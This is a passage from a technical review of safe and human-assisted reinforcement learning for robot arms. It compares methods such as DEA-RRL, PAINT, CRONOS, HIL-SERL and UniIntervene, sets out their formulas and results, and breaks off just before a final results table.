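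The paper compares the problem to a learner driver who keeps running off narrow roads, concludes that narrow roads are dangerous, and stops practising on them. An instructor who can take over just in time lets the learner keep practising. DEA-RRL (Dead-Ends Avoidance and Recovery RL) therefore scores each action by the risk that would remain if the best recovery policy took over afterwards. No policy has a lower risk than the best recovery policy, so the new score is never higher than the old one. With the same threshold, the robot is allowed every action it was allowed before, and often more.

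Zhang and colleagues describe Recovery RL's critic as scoring the task policy alone, but Thananjeyan and colleagues define the score for the task and recovery policies combined. That should make the error smaller, since the recovery policy would sometimes take over beside the glass. Some error would remain because the task policy would still be untrained at the start.

Learning the new score from recordings is harder because training the critic requires comparing all the actions available in each state to find the best, including actions that never appear in the recordings. The network's estimates for those actions may be far too optimistic, and each estimate also affects the scores of earlier states. DEA-RRL therefore trains the critic only on recorded actions, giving more weight to the safer ones. The recovery policy can still try an unrecorded action where all the recorded ones were unsafe,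 since an unknown action is better than one that is certain to fail.

### Where the threshold comes from

The method discounts the score, so a dead-end state no longer has one exact value. Zhang and colleagues restore a clear boundary by assuming that the environment has no randomness and that every dead-end state leads to failure within $H$ steps.

From a safe state, the best recovery policy never fails, so an action that leads to a safe state scores 0. From a dead-end state, even the best policy fails within $H$ steps, so the discount applies at most $H$ times to the score of the action that led there. The scores are therefore

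$$Q^*(s,a) \begin{cases} = 0 & \text{if } a \text{ leads to a safe state} \\ \ge \gamma^{H} & \text{if } a \text{ leads to a dead-end state} \end{cases}$$

If the robot carries out only actions that score below a threshold of $\gamma^H$, it blocks every action that leads into a dead end and no others. With a discount of $\gamma = 0.9$ and failure within $H = 10$ steps, the threshold is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

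The gap between 0 and 0.35 leaves some room for errors in the learned score. If failure can take 40 steps, the gap shrinks to 0.015, and a neural network will have trouble telling the two kinds of state apart. Raising the discount to 0.99 widens the gap to 0.67. But when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised the discount too far in their navigation tasks, high scores spread through most of the state space and the critic no longer separated safe from unsafe states. A designer therefore has to trade off detecting dead ends early against wrongly flagging safe states.

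The guarantee no longer holds when an action's outcome is random. An action with a 30% chance of entering a dead-end state where failure follows at the last possible moment scores about $0.3 \times 0.35$, or 0.10, and passes the threshold. An action that fails immediately 30% of the time also passes. Fatemi and colleagues' cap would limit the probability of choosing either action to 70%, while a threshold of 0.35 lets the robot take them every time. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend a smaller threshold in practice, and in their main experiments they adjusted it until DEA-RRL and Recovery RL were about equally safe during training.

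The guarantee also requires exact scores and the best possible recovery policy. A robot that uses the full safe region may reach its edge, where only one action might prevent a failure, and the learned recovery policy has to find that action. Recovery RL's excessive caution also provided a safety margin.

### Results for DEA-RRL

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on five simulated navigation tasks from Safety Gym, a standard set of environments in which a robot has to reach a target area without entering hazardous ones. Any failure ended the attempt. They tested each trained policy on 500 attempts, with these results:

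| Task | Reward, Recovery RL | Reward, DEA-RRL | Test failures, Recovery RL | Test failures, DEA-RRL | Training failures, Recovery RL | Training failures, DEA-RRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| StaticEnv | 2.8 | 2.9 | 3.8% | 2.3% | 311 | 119 |
| DynamicEnv | 7.5 | 20.8 | 0% | 1.8% | 92 | 86 |
| PointGoal1 | 1.2 | 14.1 | 7.8% | 3.5% | 408 | 236 |
| CarGoal1 | 1.8 | 15.4 | 4.3% | 9.1% | 1,006 | 786 |
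| DoggoGoal1 | 7.0 | 7.0 | 22.0% | 4.8% | 546 | 706 |

DEA-RRL earned far more reward on three tasks, which fits the claim that the old score kept the robot away from safe states. The safety results are mixed. DEA-RRL failed more often in testing on two tasks, and more often during training on Doggo, the hardest robot.

An agent with no safety method failed between 1,642 and 31,450 times during training. A third safe method, which trained a single policy to balance reward against the risk of bad outcomes, had fewer test failures than DEA-RRL on three of the five tasks, but it failed between 1,451 and 10,825 times during training. This method would suit a robot that trains in a simulator and only has to be safe afterwards.

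The low training totals for DEA-RRL leave out the two million steps recorded earlier to train its critic. Half of these steps came from random actions and half from training an ordinary agent of the kind that failed thousands of times. Collecting data this way is reasonable in a simulator, but nobody would let a real arm fail that often.

A recovery policy that doesn't depend on the task policy can also protect a policy that someone else has trained. Zhang and colleagues took the ordinary agent for PointGoal1, which earned a reward of 12.6 but failed in 75% of test attempts, and added each method's critic and recovery policy without further training:

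| PointGoal1 | Reward | Test failures | Steps controlled by the recovery policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 12.6 | 75% | none |
| With Recovery RL's critic and recovery policy | 5.5 | 11.6% | 55% |
| With DEA-RRL's critic and recovery policy | 10.6 | 0% | 28% |

This is the most useful of their results because the policy kept most of its reward and had no failures in 500 attempts. Its true failure rate is therefore probably below 0.6%. Results varied more on the other tasks. With Doggo, the recovery policy took over from the original policy for 78% of the steps. None of the tests used a physical robot or involved handling objects.

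### What target states add

Fatemi and colleagues originally proposed a score without discounting, which would avoid the problem of choosing how far ahead to look. In *Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues (2026) found that this score can be badly wrong if the network learns from failures alone. They trained such a network on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, with random disturbances pushing it as it hopped. They then ran 4,000 simulations from each test state and counted the state as safe if the robot succeeded in at least 99% of them. The network called every state unsafe, which was correct for 74.6% of the states and wrong for 23.6%.

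The training rule helps explain the result. Let $U(x)$ be the estimated probability of never failing from state $x$. The rule sets $U(x)$ to 0 in failure states and otherwise to the value of the next state, $U(x')$. A network that outputs 0 everywhere satisfies this rule, because each state's value then matches the next state's and no training target is above 0. Discounting the risk rules out this solution. If the risk in a non-failure state must equal $\gamma$ times the next state's risk, with $\gamma < 1$, then a risk of 1 everywhere, which corresponds to $U = 0$, no longer satisfies the rule.

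For some robots, it is correct to predict eventual failure from every state. If a hopping robot has a 0.1% chance of falling at each step, it has a more than 99% chance of falling within 5,000 steps, and over an unlimited time it is certain to fall. A score for the probability of ever failing is then the same in every state, so it is of no use for choosing actions.

Fontanari and colleagues solve both problems by adding target states, in which the robot has completed its task. Their reach-avoid value function is

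$$V(x) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } x \text{ is a failure state} \\ 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is a target state} \\ \mathbb{E}\left[V(x')\right] & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The value is the probability that the robot reaches the target before it fails. Target states have a value of 1 and raise the values of nearby states, while failure states have a value of 0 and lower them. Reaching the target also ends the task, so the robot no longer has to survive forever to count as safe.

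This also shows why the method of Fatemi and colleagues could work without discounting. In the bridge game, reaching the other side ends the attempt with a value of 0 instead of −1, so that ending already serves as a target state. Recordings that contain only deliberate failures, like those for Recovery RL, have no such ending, so a critic trained on them needs a discount or some examples of success.

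The reach-avoid value was accurate enough to use as a switch between two policies. On Hopper, the researchers combined a fast policy that had trained without disturbances with a slower, steadier backup policy. At each step they simulated the proposed action 100 times and switched to the backup if its estimated chance of success from the resulting states averaged less than 99%. They ran 100 attempts at each disturbance level and repeated the experiment 11 times:

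| Largest disturbance (m/s) | Success rate, fast policy alone | Success rate with the switch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| 0.15 | 90.8% | 97.2% |
| 0.20 | 83.1% | 91.0% |

The network had trained on disturbances of up to 0.15, and in that range the switch prevented about 70% of falls. It still missed its target of 99%. Fontanari and colleagues think this is because the fast policy took the robot into states unlike those in the training data. The method also needs a simulator to predict the next states, and training for Hopper took about eight and a half hours.

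A reach-avoid value measures one fixed policy's chances of success, here the backup's, so a low value doesn't prove that a state is a dead end. A better policy might still succeed from the same state. Zhang and colleagues make the same objection to Recovery RL, and Fontanari and colleagues plan to learn the best policy together with its value.

The method also assumes that every attempt eventually reaches a target or a failure state. The peg that rolls out of reach in the earlier example violates this assumption, since the assembly is never finished and nothing breaks. The values of the states that follow only have to be consistent with one another, so the network could assign them all 0.9 as easily as 0. To get the right value, the designer has to label the lost peg as a failure or count an attempt as failed when it runs out of time.

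## Robots that call for help once they are stuck

When a peg rolls out of a robot's reach, no failure sensor goes off, because nothing has broken. The robot can keep closing its gripper on empty air for hours without learning anything about the task. If it trains without regular resets, somebody has to watch for such moments. In 2022, Xie and colleagues proposed PAINT (Proactive Agent Interventions), a method that lets the robot detect the problem itself and call a person. The robot asks for help after it has entered an irreversible state, one it can't return from by itself, whereas Martínez and colleagues' planning robot asks before a risky action.

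In the manipulation tests, the robot switches between two policies every 300 steps. A forward policy attempts the task, and a backward policy brings the scene back towards the states in a few demonstrations so that the robot can try again. PAINT adds this cycle:

1. The robot practises until a classifier, a small neural network, rates its current state as more likely irreversible than reversible.
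2. It makes 300 random moves, which provide extra examples of what being stuck looks like, and then requests a reset.
3. A person puts the scene back and labels the states since the last reset as reversible or irreversible.
4. The robot retrains the classifier on all the labels so far and starts the next run.

### A reward below the worst possible

To learn to avoid irreversible states, the robot replaces the task's reward $r(s,a)$ with

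$$\tilde r(s,a) = \begin{cases} r(s,a) & \text{if the next state is reversible} \\ R_{\min} - \epsilon & \text{if the next state is irreversible} \end{cases}$$

where $R_{\min}$ is the lowest reward the task can give and $\epsilon$ is a small margin. A stuck robot stays stuck, so it receives the low reward at every later step too. An action that leads to an irreversible state is therefore worth exactly

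$$Q(s,a) = \frac{R_{\min} - \epsilon}{1-\gamma}$$

With $R_{\min} = 0$, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, that value is −10. The robot uses it directly as its learning target, so the action that lost the peg gets the full penalty at once. In ordinary Q-learning, the penalty for a mistake moves back one step at a time.

The penalty comes from earlier model-based work by Thomas and colleagues, where it had to grow with the delay $H^*$ between a dead end and the resulting failure. PAINT applies the penalty from the first irreversible state, so there is no delay. Setting $H^* = 0$ in their formula gives $C > -r_{\min}$, so the penalty reward $-C$ only has to be lower than $r_{\min}$.

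If actions have deterministic outcomes, any $\epsilon$ above 0 is enough to rank every action that leads to an irreversible state below every action that doesn't. Xie and colleagues also prove a much narrower version for random outcomes. With $\gamma = 0.99$, it compares reasonably safe actions only with actions that leave the robot less than a 1% chance of staying unstuck. It doesn't show that the robot will prefer a placement that drops the peg 2% of the time to one that drops it 20% of the time, although the riskier placement incurs a larger penalty on average.

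States from the current run have no labels yet, so the robot averages the two cases for them, weighted by the classifier's output $\hat R(s')$, which lies between 0 (irreversible) and 1 (reversible). On a tabletop task, the robot succeeded almost 100% of the time with these estimates, but only about 60% of the time when it treated all unlabelled states as reversible.

The robot calls for help when the same output falls below 0.5. With a lower threshold, it may stay stuck for longer before calling, and with a higher one it may call when nothing is wrong. Among the five thresholds tested (0.1 to 0.9), 0.5 worked well on every task, while 0.9 sometimes gave worse results.

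### Seventeen questions for 100,000 steps

The person doesn't need to label every step of a long run, which would take far more time than the reset, because each run changes from reversible to irreversible states at most once. Every state after the first irreversible one is also irreversible, because if the robot could return from a later state, it could also return from the first one by going through that later state.

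It is enough to find the first irreversible state, which binary search does quickly. Suppose a run lasts 100,000 steps and the peg falls off the table at step 70,000. The person looks at step 50,000 and sees the peg on the table, so it fell later. At step 75,000 the peg is gone, so it fell between those two steps. Each answer halves the steps left to search, so a run of $T$ steps needs about $\log_2 T$ answers, or 17 for this run. The number of questions also falls as training goes on, because a robot that gets stuck less often produces fewer and longer runs.

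This shortcut doesn't work for ordinary safety labels. A car can break the speed limit, slow down and break it again, so the person can't infer the label at one moment from the label at the moment before.

Binary search is also sensitive to mistakes. If the person answers each question correctly 95% of the time, all 17 answers are right in only 42% of runs ($0.95^{17}$), and one wrong answer at the start can mislabel up to 50,000 states. Xie and colleagues simulated errors in a maze with trenches that the agent can't leave. The labeller mistook a trench for reversible 20% of the time, and the method took a majority vote over ten neighbouring states. The agent reached the goal 60% of the time, or 80% when the errors instead made safe states near the trenches look irreversible. These errors were independent of one another, but a person who misjudges one camera image will probably misjudge the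 next nine too, so voting is likely to help less with real people.

### What an imperfect classifier can cost

Let $\delta$ be the classifier's largest error on any state. Xie and colleagues prove that if the robot learns the best policy according to this classifier, then

$$V_{\text{best}} - V_{\text{learned}} \;\le\; \frac{2\,\delta\,D}{(1-\gamma)^2}, \qquad \text{with } D = R_{\max} - R_{\min} + \epsilon$$

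$V_{\text{best}}$ is the value of an action under the best possible policy, and $V_{\text{learned}}$ is its value under the policy the robot learns. The upper limit on the loss is proportional to the classifier's worst error and to the range of the rewards, and it rises steeply as the robot gives more weight to the distant future.

The bound is very loose. With rewards between 0 and 1, $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound allows a loss of 220 for an error of 0.01, even though the best and worst possible values differ by only 110. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than 1 would require the classifier to be accurate to within about 0.00005 on every state.

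In the maze, the agent learned the task even though the classifier's worst error must have been close to 1. By the end of training, the classifier correctly rated the path to the goal as reversible but rated everything else as irreversible, including open floor from which the agent could easily have returned. The researchers count this mistake as an advantage because the agent wasted less time away from the path. It would become a disadvantage if the goal later moved to that open floor, since the robot would avoid the area and call for help whenever it got there.

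### Judging reversibility without labels

Two earlier methods need no labels from a person. In *Leave no Trace*, a reset policy learns to bring the robot back to its starting position, and its value function estimates how well the robot could return after a proposed action. If the estimate is below a threshold, the robot does not take the action and the reset policy takes over, much as a recovery policy does in methods with a safety critic. In a simulated pushing task where the puck can slide out of the workspace, the agent needed half as many manual resets as an ordinary agent and eventually earned as much reward. A simulated runner that could fall off a cliff needed about a tenth as many resets as an ordinary agent and ended with a higher reward.

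A robot that calls for a manual reset after failing to return isn't necessarily in an irreversible state. Early in training, the reset policy can't return from most states, so the robot calls a person to fix some that it could later have recovered from by itself. On the pushing task, allowing four attempts to return instead of one cut manual resets by a further factor of 2.5 and lowered the reward by less than a quarter.

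The second method uses the order of events to detect irreversible transitions. *There Is No Turning Back* (Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues, 2021) trained a network to put shuffled pairs of events into the order in which they happened. *Self-Supervised Reversibility-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Ferret, 2021) illustrates this with two falling objects. A glass is always on the table before it is in pieces on the floor, so the network can order the two events with certainty. A rubber ball bounces back up, so "on the floor" comes before "at table height" about as often as after it. If the network is very confident about the order, the method treats the transition as irreversible.

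In reversibility-aware exploration, the agent receives a fixed penalty for irreversible transitions but may still make them. This suits Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets and can't pull them back out of a corner, because some levels can't be solved without an irreversible push. Ferret estimates that about half of all levels require at least one, and an agent trained with the penalty solved virtually all levels. A stricter version rejects every transition whose estimated irreversibility is above a threshold. With a well-chosen threshold, even an agent that moved at random could balance a pole on a cart for 50,000 steps, the maximum in that test, while standard agents typically lasted fewer than 3,000.

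But the order of events is only a stand-in for reversibility. If a robot has always pushed a cup from left to right, the network will predict that order with high confidence, even though the robot could push the cup back. The network also compares only events that are close together in time. Ferret shows a Sokoban box that the player can free from a wall, but only with 17 separate actions, so a ten-step window would never cover the whole manoeuvre. *Learning to Undo* (2025) criticises this short window and the use of a single threshold for every situation. It instead estimates reversibility from whether the agent gets back within a chosen number of steps.

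### Test results

Xie and colleagues tested PAINT on four simulated tasks, with five training runs for each. In the tabletop task, a gripper had to move a mug to one of four positions. If the gripper dropped the mug beyond a boundary, it could not pick it up again. In the peg task, the peg could fall off the table. The runner was a two-legged robot that could flip onto its back.

| | Tabletop | Peg insertion | Maze | Runner |
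|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resets | 80 | 124 | fixed, every 500 steps | about 750 |
| Labels from a person | 1,021 | 2,083 | 3,260 | 8,748 |
| Labels if every step needs one | not tested | not tested | 200,000 | 3 million |

The two manipulation tasks used about 13 and 17 labels per reset, close to the 15 that binary search needs for a run of 25,000 steps. If each answer took five seconds, the person would spend about 85 minutes labeling the tabletop task. In the maze, the difference would be between four and a half hours and 278 hours.

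Ordinary training on the tabletop task resets every 2,000 steps, so it would use 1,500 resets over 3 million steps. Xie and colleagues report that PAINT also needed up to 15 times fewer resets than *Leave no Trace* and reversibility-aware exploration. A robot with a backward policy but no way to call for help used only 10 resets and made no meaningful progress. On the runner, PAINT learned with about as few resets as a version that received the correct label at every step, so the classifier's mistakes added few resets there.

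The advantage over the two older methods is real but probably smaller than 15 to 1. The researchers gave *Leave no Trace* only one attempt to return before it called for a reset, the setting that produces the most calls. Reversibility-aware exploration had no rule for calling a person until the researchers added one. Neither older method uses labels, and PAINT's labels take time. If a reset takes half a minute and each label five seconds, a reset with 17 labels takes almost two minutes, nearly four times as long as a reset alone. A robot that needs a tenth as many resets would still save the person a good deal of work.

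Later methods also try to reduce the need for labels. *When Learning Is Out of Reach, Reset* (2023) detects irreversible transitions without supervision. On a simulated task where a robot searches rooms for an object, it had a higher success rate than ordinary training and used 99.97% fewer resets. *Robust and Scalable Autonomous Reinforcement Learning in Irreversible Environments* (Lee, 2025) recognises irreversible states by how the agent behaves in them instead of by what they look like, and also reports fewer manual resets than existing methods. Using behaviour could help with unfamiliar dead ends, since a robot that has lost its peg may make the same useless movements wherever the peg went.

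### When the robot doesn't know it is stuck

Unfamiliar dead ends are PAINT's main weakness. The classifier learns from labels that the person gives only at a reset. If the robot gets stuck in a new way late in training, the classifier may rate the state as reversible. The robot then doesn't call for help, so the classifier doesn't get the labels that would correct the mistake. In the tabletop test, an automatic reset every 200,000 steps limited the damage. A real robot that makes ten decisions a second would need more than five and a half hours to take that many steps.

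In addition to the 1,021 labels, the tabletop robot received 1,000 randomly generated examples of irreversible states before training. A designer can generate such examples only for dead ends they have thought of.

All the tests were run in simulation, where the robot received the exact coordinates of the mug or peg. These make it easy to tell whether an object has crossed a boundary. A real robot would have to work this out from camera images in which its own arm may hide the object. Because the robot has to get stuck before it asks for help, PAINT suits only tasks where a person can undo the harm. It also treats all dead ends as equally bad. *Leave no Trace* has the same limitation and gives the example of a robot that treats breaking a wine glass as no worse than pushing a block out of reach.

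### Objects that drift out of reach

Since PAINT, many researchers have started using RL to improve vision-language-action models (VLAs), large pre-trained models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. A robot with such a model can already handle objects, which might make it less likely to get stuck. *CRONOS* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tested how VLAs learn when resets are rare.

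Their simulated benchmark has four scenes, each with two objects and two receptacles, and tasks of the form "put this object on that receptacle". Each task lasts 80 steps and, unless the scene is reset, starts where the previous one ended. Two VLAs, OpenVLA and SpatialVLA, both had a success rate of 65% when the scene was reset after every task. Their rates fell to 37% and 25%, respectively, with a reset after every fourth task, and to 0% and 2% with a reset after every 32nd.

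Part of the problem was the arm's starting position. Both models had learned from demonstrations that usually begin with the arm in a standard position, and they did badly when it started somewhere else. The arm can return to that position without human help. Returning it there raised SpatialVLA's success rate by 25 percentage points with a reset after every fourth task and by 10 points with a reset after every 32nd.

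The rest of the problem came from the objects. Success peaked right after each reset, then fell as failed grasps and poor placements scattered the objects, until some lay beyond the robot's reach or on the floor. After that, nothing the robot did could earn reward on tasks that needed those objects. If one of the two objects falls during the fifth task after a reset, about half of the next 27 tasks are impossible.

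Wu and colleagues then added a simple check. Before each new task, a script looks for any object that has fallen off the table or lies outside the arm's reach, and resets the scene if it finds one. These are SpatialVLA's success rates with a scheduled reset after every 32nd task:

| Training method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Scheduled resets only | 2% |
| Arm also returns to its standard position | 14% |
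| More frequent scene resets early in training as well | 40% |
| Reset whenever an object is out of reach, instead of more frequent early resets | 64% |

The last figure is almost the same as the 65% from resetting after every task. Because the check triggers extra resets, the researchers also compared the methods when each was allowed 1,000 resets, and the check still gave the best results. Scheduled resets often tidy a scene that the robot could still use. If an object falls soon afterwards, the robot is then stuck for dozens of tasks.

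Learned resetting did no better than scheduled resets. Following *Leave no Trace*, Wu and colleagues trained SpatialVLA to put each object back on the table between tasks. Another version, which also moved objects to the other receptacle for variety, failed to learn any of the tasks. They give two reasons: putting an object back is as hard to learn as the original task, so it uses up practice time, and the robot can knock things out of reach while it practises resetting. One can add a simpler reason, which is that the arm cannot reach an object once it is on the floor, so there is no reset for the policy to learn.

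The benchmark's version of *Leave no Trace* appears to include only the reset task, without the value function that blocks actions the robot can't undo or the call for help after failed attempts. Those are the parts that deal with irreversible states, so the benchmark is not quite a fair test of the method.

The check has an unfair advantage because it reads the objects' exact positions from the simulator. Wu and colleagues leave a version that works from camera images to future work. PAINT's classifier could in principle serve as that version, but they didn't test it.

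Their results also suggest that resetting too often is a mistake. A robot trained with a reset after every fourth task handled untidy scenes better than one trained with a reset after every task. When objects touched or overlapped at the start, SpatialVLA's success rate was 64% with rare resets and 55% with frequent ones. On the second of four tasks in a row, it was 33% with rare resets and 18% with frequent ones. Practice in a messy scene is useful as long as the robot can still reach everything, so a good detector has to distinguish messy scenes from dead ends.

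### Training with nobody in the room

Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Find Something You Can't Do*, take this idea furthest on a real arm. They argue that a robot able to restore any scene would already have most of the skill it is supposed to be learning, so their robot doesn't try to restore the scene. After each attempt, a vision-language model identifies which tasks on a fixed list are possible in the current scene and favours those at which the robot has recently done badly. For instance, if a cube has ended up in the bowl, the robot can practise taking it out. Across eight tasks, the success rate, as judged by human assessors, rose from 55% to 71.9%. In a representative six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts and a person had to restore the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average, which is often enough that somebody has to stay nearby.

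Other recent work automates more of the recovery. In *ENPIRE* (2026), coding agents build reset routines from simple manipulation skills and return the robot to the start of the hardest part of a task, such as inserting a pin. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses a learned recovery policy, but still relies on people for rare, unsafe or unfamiliar failures that the policy can't resolve. Such routines can greatly reduce the number of calls for help, but can't eliminate them if objects can leave the robot's reach, because the robot can't retrieve those objects itself.

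A method that needs no person must therefore either keep the robot out of irreversible states from the first day, before it has learned what they look like, or work in an environment that has none. Designers can sometimes create such an environment. In the original peg task, raised edges kept the peg from rolling off the table, and Xie and colleagues had to remove them to create a dead end for PAINT to detect. On a real workbench, adding raised edges may prevent more calls for help than improving the classifier, though they won't help with a peg that jams in the wrong hole.

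## Human takeovers during training on real robot arms

PAINT's robot calls a person once it is stuck, but a person already watching can take the controls earlier, while the robot can still recover. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained real arms this way with HIL-SERL, a system they describe in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*. HIL-SERL has since become a standard baseline. For example, *ReF-HIL* (2026) compares its method with HIL-SERL on five real tasks, and *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) cites HIL-SERL as a leading case of RL with human help.

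### How HIL-SERL trains a robot

The robot learns from small camera images and from sensor readings such as the position of its arm. It receives a reward of 1 when the task is complete and 0 otherwise. Training goes as follows:

1. A person steers the arm through the task for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else. A classifier learns from them to recognise a completed task, and its output serves as the reward.
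2. The person gives 20 to 30 demonstrations, which the system saves in a demonstration store.
3. The robot starts to practise while the person watches. When it goes wrong, the person takes over with a SpaceMouse, a hand controller that moves the gripper in three dimensions, and then hands control back.
4. The system saves the person's moves both in the demonstration store and in a second store with the robot's own experience. The robot's own moves go only into the second store.
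5. The learning program draws half of every training batch from each store and updates the policy. Practice continues until the robot succeeds without help.

Saving takeovers in both stores gives them extra weight. If the demonstration store holds 6,000 steps and the other store holds 36,000, the program uses each takeover step seven times as often as a step the robot took by itself.

The robot estimates how much reward follows from each move, whoever made it, rather than simply copying the person, so it can drop a clumsy correction once it finds something faster. Luo and colleagues advise against long takeovers that finish the task, because these make the robot overestimate the value of its situation, especially early in training. Correcting one specific mistake and leaving the rest to the robot works better.

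HIL-SERL doesn't penalise the robot for needing a takeover, whereas Saunders and colleagues penalised every blocked action. If the person lifts the arm away just before it bends a memory card, the only consequence for the robot is a delay. With a discount factor of 0.99, a 20-step detour lowers the value of the attempt by 18%, while a bent card would have reduced it to zero. The delay therefore discourages the mistake, but much less than the danger justifies. RLIF, an earlier method that Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) describe in *UniIntervene++*, instead gives the robot a negative reward whenever a takeover begins.

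### Results against imitation learning

Luo and colleagues tested each trained policy 100 times on 12 tasks. HIL-SERL succeeded every time, so its true failure rate on each task is probably below 3%. The table gives the training time and the success rate of imitation learning, in which the robot copies what the person did.

| Task | HIL-SERL training | Success rate, imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% |
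| Mounting a solid-state drive | 1 h | 79% |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% |
| Pressing a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 h | 77% |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 h | 79% |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 h | 35% |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel with two arms | 2 h | 41% |
| Passing an object between two arms | 2.5 h | 79% |
| Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% |
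| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 8% |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% |

Imitation had an average success rate of 49.7% and took 9.6 seconds per task, compared with 5.4 seconds for HIL-SERL. The comparison is fairly direct on ten of the tasks, because the imitation method (HG-DAgger) had as many demonstrations and practice attempts as HIL-SERL and a similar number of takeovers. The main difference was that HIL-SERL also learned from the reward.

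Luo and colleagues tested how much the takeovers contributed by removing them on three tasks and providing 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. The success rate fell to 48% for the memory card and to 0% for the dashboard panel, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot never succeeded at any of the three tasks.

The Jenga task has the most obvious dead-end state, a collapsed tower, but it is also the task where the researchers didn't use live takeovers, because the whip moves too fast for anybody to correct. A takeover can protect a memory card because the arm pushes it in slowly. For Jenga, the robot started from 30 demonstrations and learned the rest by trial and error, which is acceptable when failure only means rebuilding a tower.

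The trained policies could also recover from some mishaps on their own. When the researchers forced a gripper open mid-task, the robot picked the part up again and carried on. The researchers showed these recoveries on video but gave no success rates, and they did not test the policies in unfamiliar surroundings. Each task also needed training from scratch.

### What a takeover demands of the person

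When a person confirms actions, they approve or reject one proposed move, and the robot can wait for the answer. In HIL-SERL, the arm keeps moving without waiting for approval, so the operator has to notice the problem, decide when to step in and steer the arm out of trouble. They therefore need to be able to do at least part of the task with a hand controller. The robot can learn more from a takeover than from a rejection, because a takeover provides a good sequence of moves starting from the situation the robot couldn't handle.

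Human takeovers require an operator's constant attention. The training times in the table add up to almost 24 hours, and somebody had to be available for nearly all of it. The intervention rate eventually fell to zero on the tasks for which Luo and colleagues plot it, but the operator had to keep watching to know that the robot no longer needed help. Fatigue and the habit of waiting for visible trouble are problems here too.

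### UniIntervene: stepping in when progress stalls

*UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, June 2026) adds an automatic helper to HIL-SERL for attempts in which the robot is doing nothing dangerous but is making no progress. The researchers consider such attempts the main reason for takeovers.

The helper relies on an estimate $V$ of how far the task has progressed, from 0 to 1. A network learns this estimate before training from recorded attempts. In successful recordings the target rises evenly from 0 to 1, and in failed ones it stays at 0. A low value alone is a poor reason to step in, because it often dips briefly while the robot aligns a part or adjusts its grip. The helper therefore looks at the trend over the last eight steps:

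$$R_t = (1 - V_t)\sum_{i=0}^{7} 0.9^{\,i}\,\bigl(0.005 - \Delta V_{t-i}\bigr)$$

$\Delta V$ is the change in the estimate from one step to the next. Each term is positive if the estimate rose by less than 0.005. In a successful memory-card insertion of 42 steps, the estimate rises by about 0.024 per step on average, so the terms are mostly negative. If the arm presses the card against the edge of the slot and the estimate stays flat, all eight terms are positive. The system converts $R_t$ into a score between 0 and 1 and intervenes at 0.5, which corresponds to $R_t = 0$. In practice, a second network predicts $R_t$, so the switch may happen slightly before or after $R_t$ reaches 0.

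The helper then searches a memory of 120 to 240 earlier recoveries for the situation most like the current one. Its target is the better state that followed in that recording, and a recovery policy steers the arm towards it for eight steps. The robot also learns from these moves. The person still has to take over when the situation is unsafe or unlike anything in the memory.

Deng and colleagues compared the systems on a real arm, with 20 test attempts per task for the success rate and three training runs for the intervention rate:

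| Task | Success, HIL-SERL | Success, UniIntervene | Intervention rate, HIL-SERL | Intervention rate, UniIntervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an eggplant | 90% | 95% | 28.7% | 10.0% |
| Insert a tube | 60% | 70% | 30.2% | 15.8% |
| Insert a memory card | 85% | 95% | 32.3% | 12.1% |
| Wipe a whiteboard | 85% | 90% | 30.5% | 10.9% |
| Fold a towel | 85% | 90% | 49.8% | 24.1% |
| Average | 81% | 88% | 34.3% | 14.6% |

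The paper describes the higher success rate as a gain of 8.6%, which is the relative increase from 81% to 88%. The difference is one or two attempts out of 20 on each task, and chance could easily produce the overall difference across all 100 attempts. The drop in human control is the better reason to use the method because it is much larger and appears on every task.

HIL-SERL scored 85% on the memory card task in Deng and colleagues' test, below the 100% that Luo and colleagues reported, but the tasks differed. Deng and colleagues required the card to latch, whereas Luo and colleagues stopped short of the latch so that they could reset the card easily.

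Another system in the comparison had a recovery policy that took over when a network predicted failure. Its intervention rate was 24.6% and its success rate was 77%. Deng and colleagues attribute these results to failures that are hard to see, such as a card that is almost in its slot. The trend in task progress seems to be a better signal for these tasks.

This approach is less suited to dead ends. If a peg rolls out of reach, the estimate stops rising and the helper steps in, but no movement of the arm can bring the peg back. A robot carrying a badly held cup towards a shelf is more dangerous, because it appears to make steady progress until the cup falls, so the helper has no reason to act. The intervention rates also leave out the work of collecting the earlier recordings used to build the value network and the memory.

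### UniIntervene++: learning which kind of help to use

UniIntervene's helper learns before training and doesn't change afterwards, while the robot keeps improving. Help that is useful in the first ten minutes can later stop the robot from practising what it has nearly mastered. In October 2026 Lin and colleagues, from the same group, replaced the fixed rule with a scheduler that learns during training. It chooses among three controllers:

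- The robot's own policy, which is still learning.
- Trajectory correction, which steers the gripper back to a point on the path of a successful demonstration.
- CodePolicy, a program for the task at hand that combines simple movements and gripper commands, using the estimated positions of the objects.

The scheduler chooses a controller based on the reward it expects from each. It learns these expected rewards with a form of Q-learning, using the task reward minus penalties for using either kind of help and for taking long. From time to time, it must leave the robot's policy in control for a fixed period. These periods become longer if the policy keeps up with the demonstration and stays close enough to its path, and shorter if the policy strays too far or somebody has to stop it for safety. Without such trials, the scheduler might keep choosing a reliable helper after the robot no longer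 needs one.

The following results come from three rounds of 20 test attempts per task:

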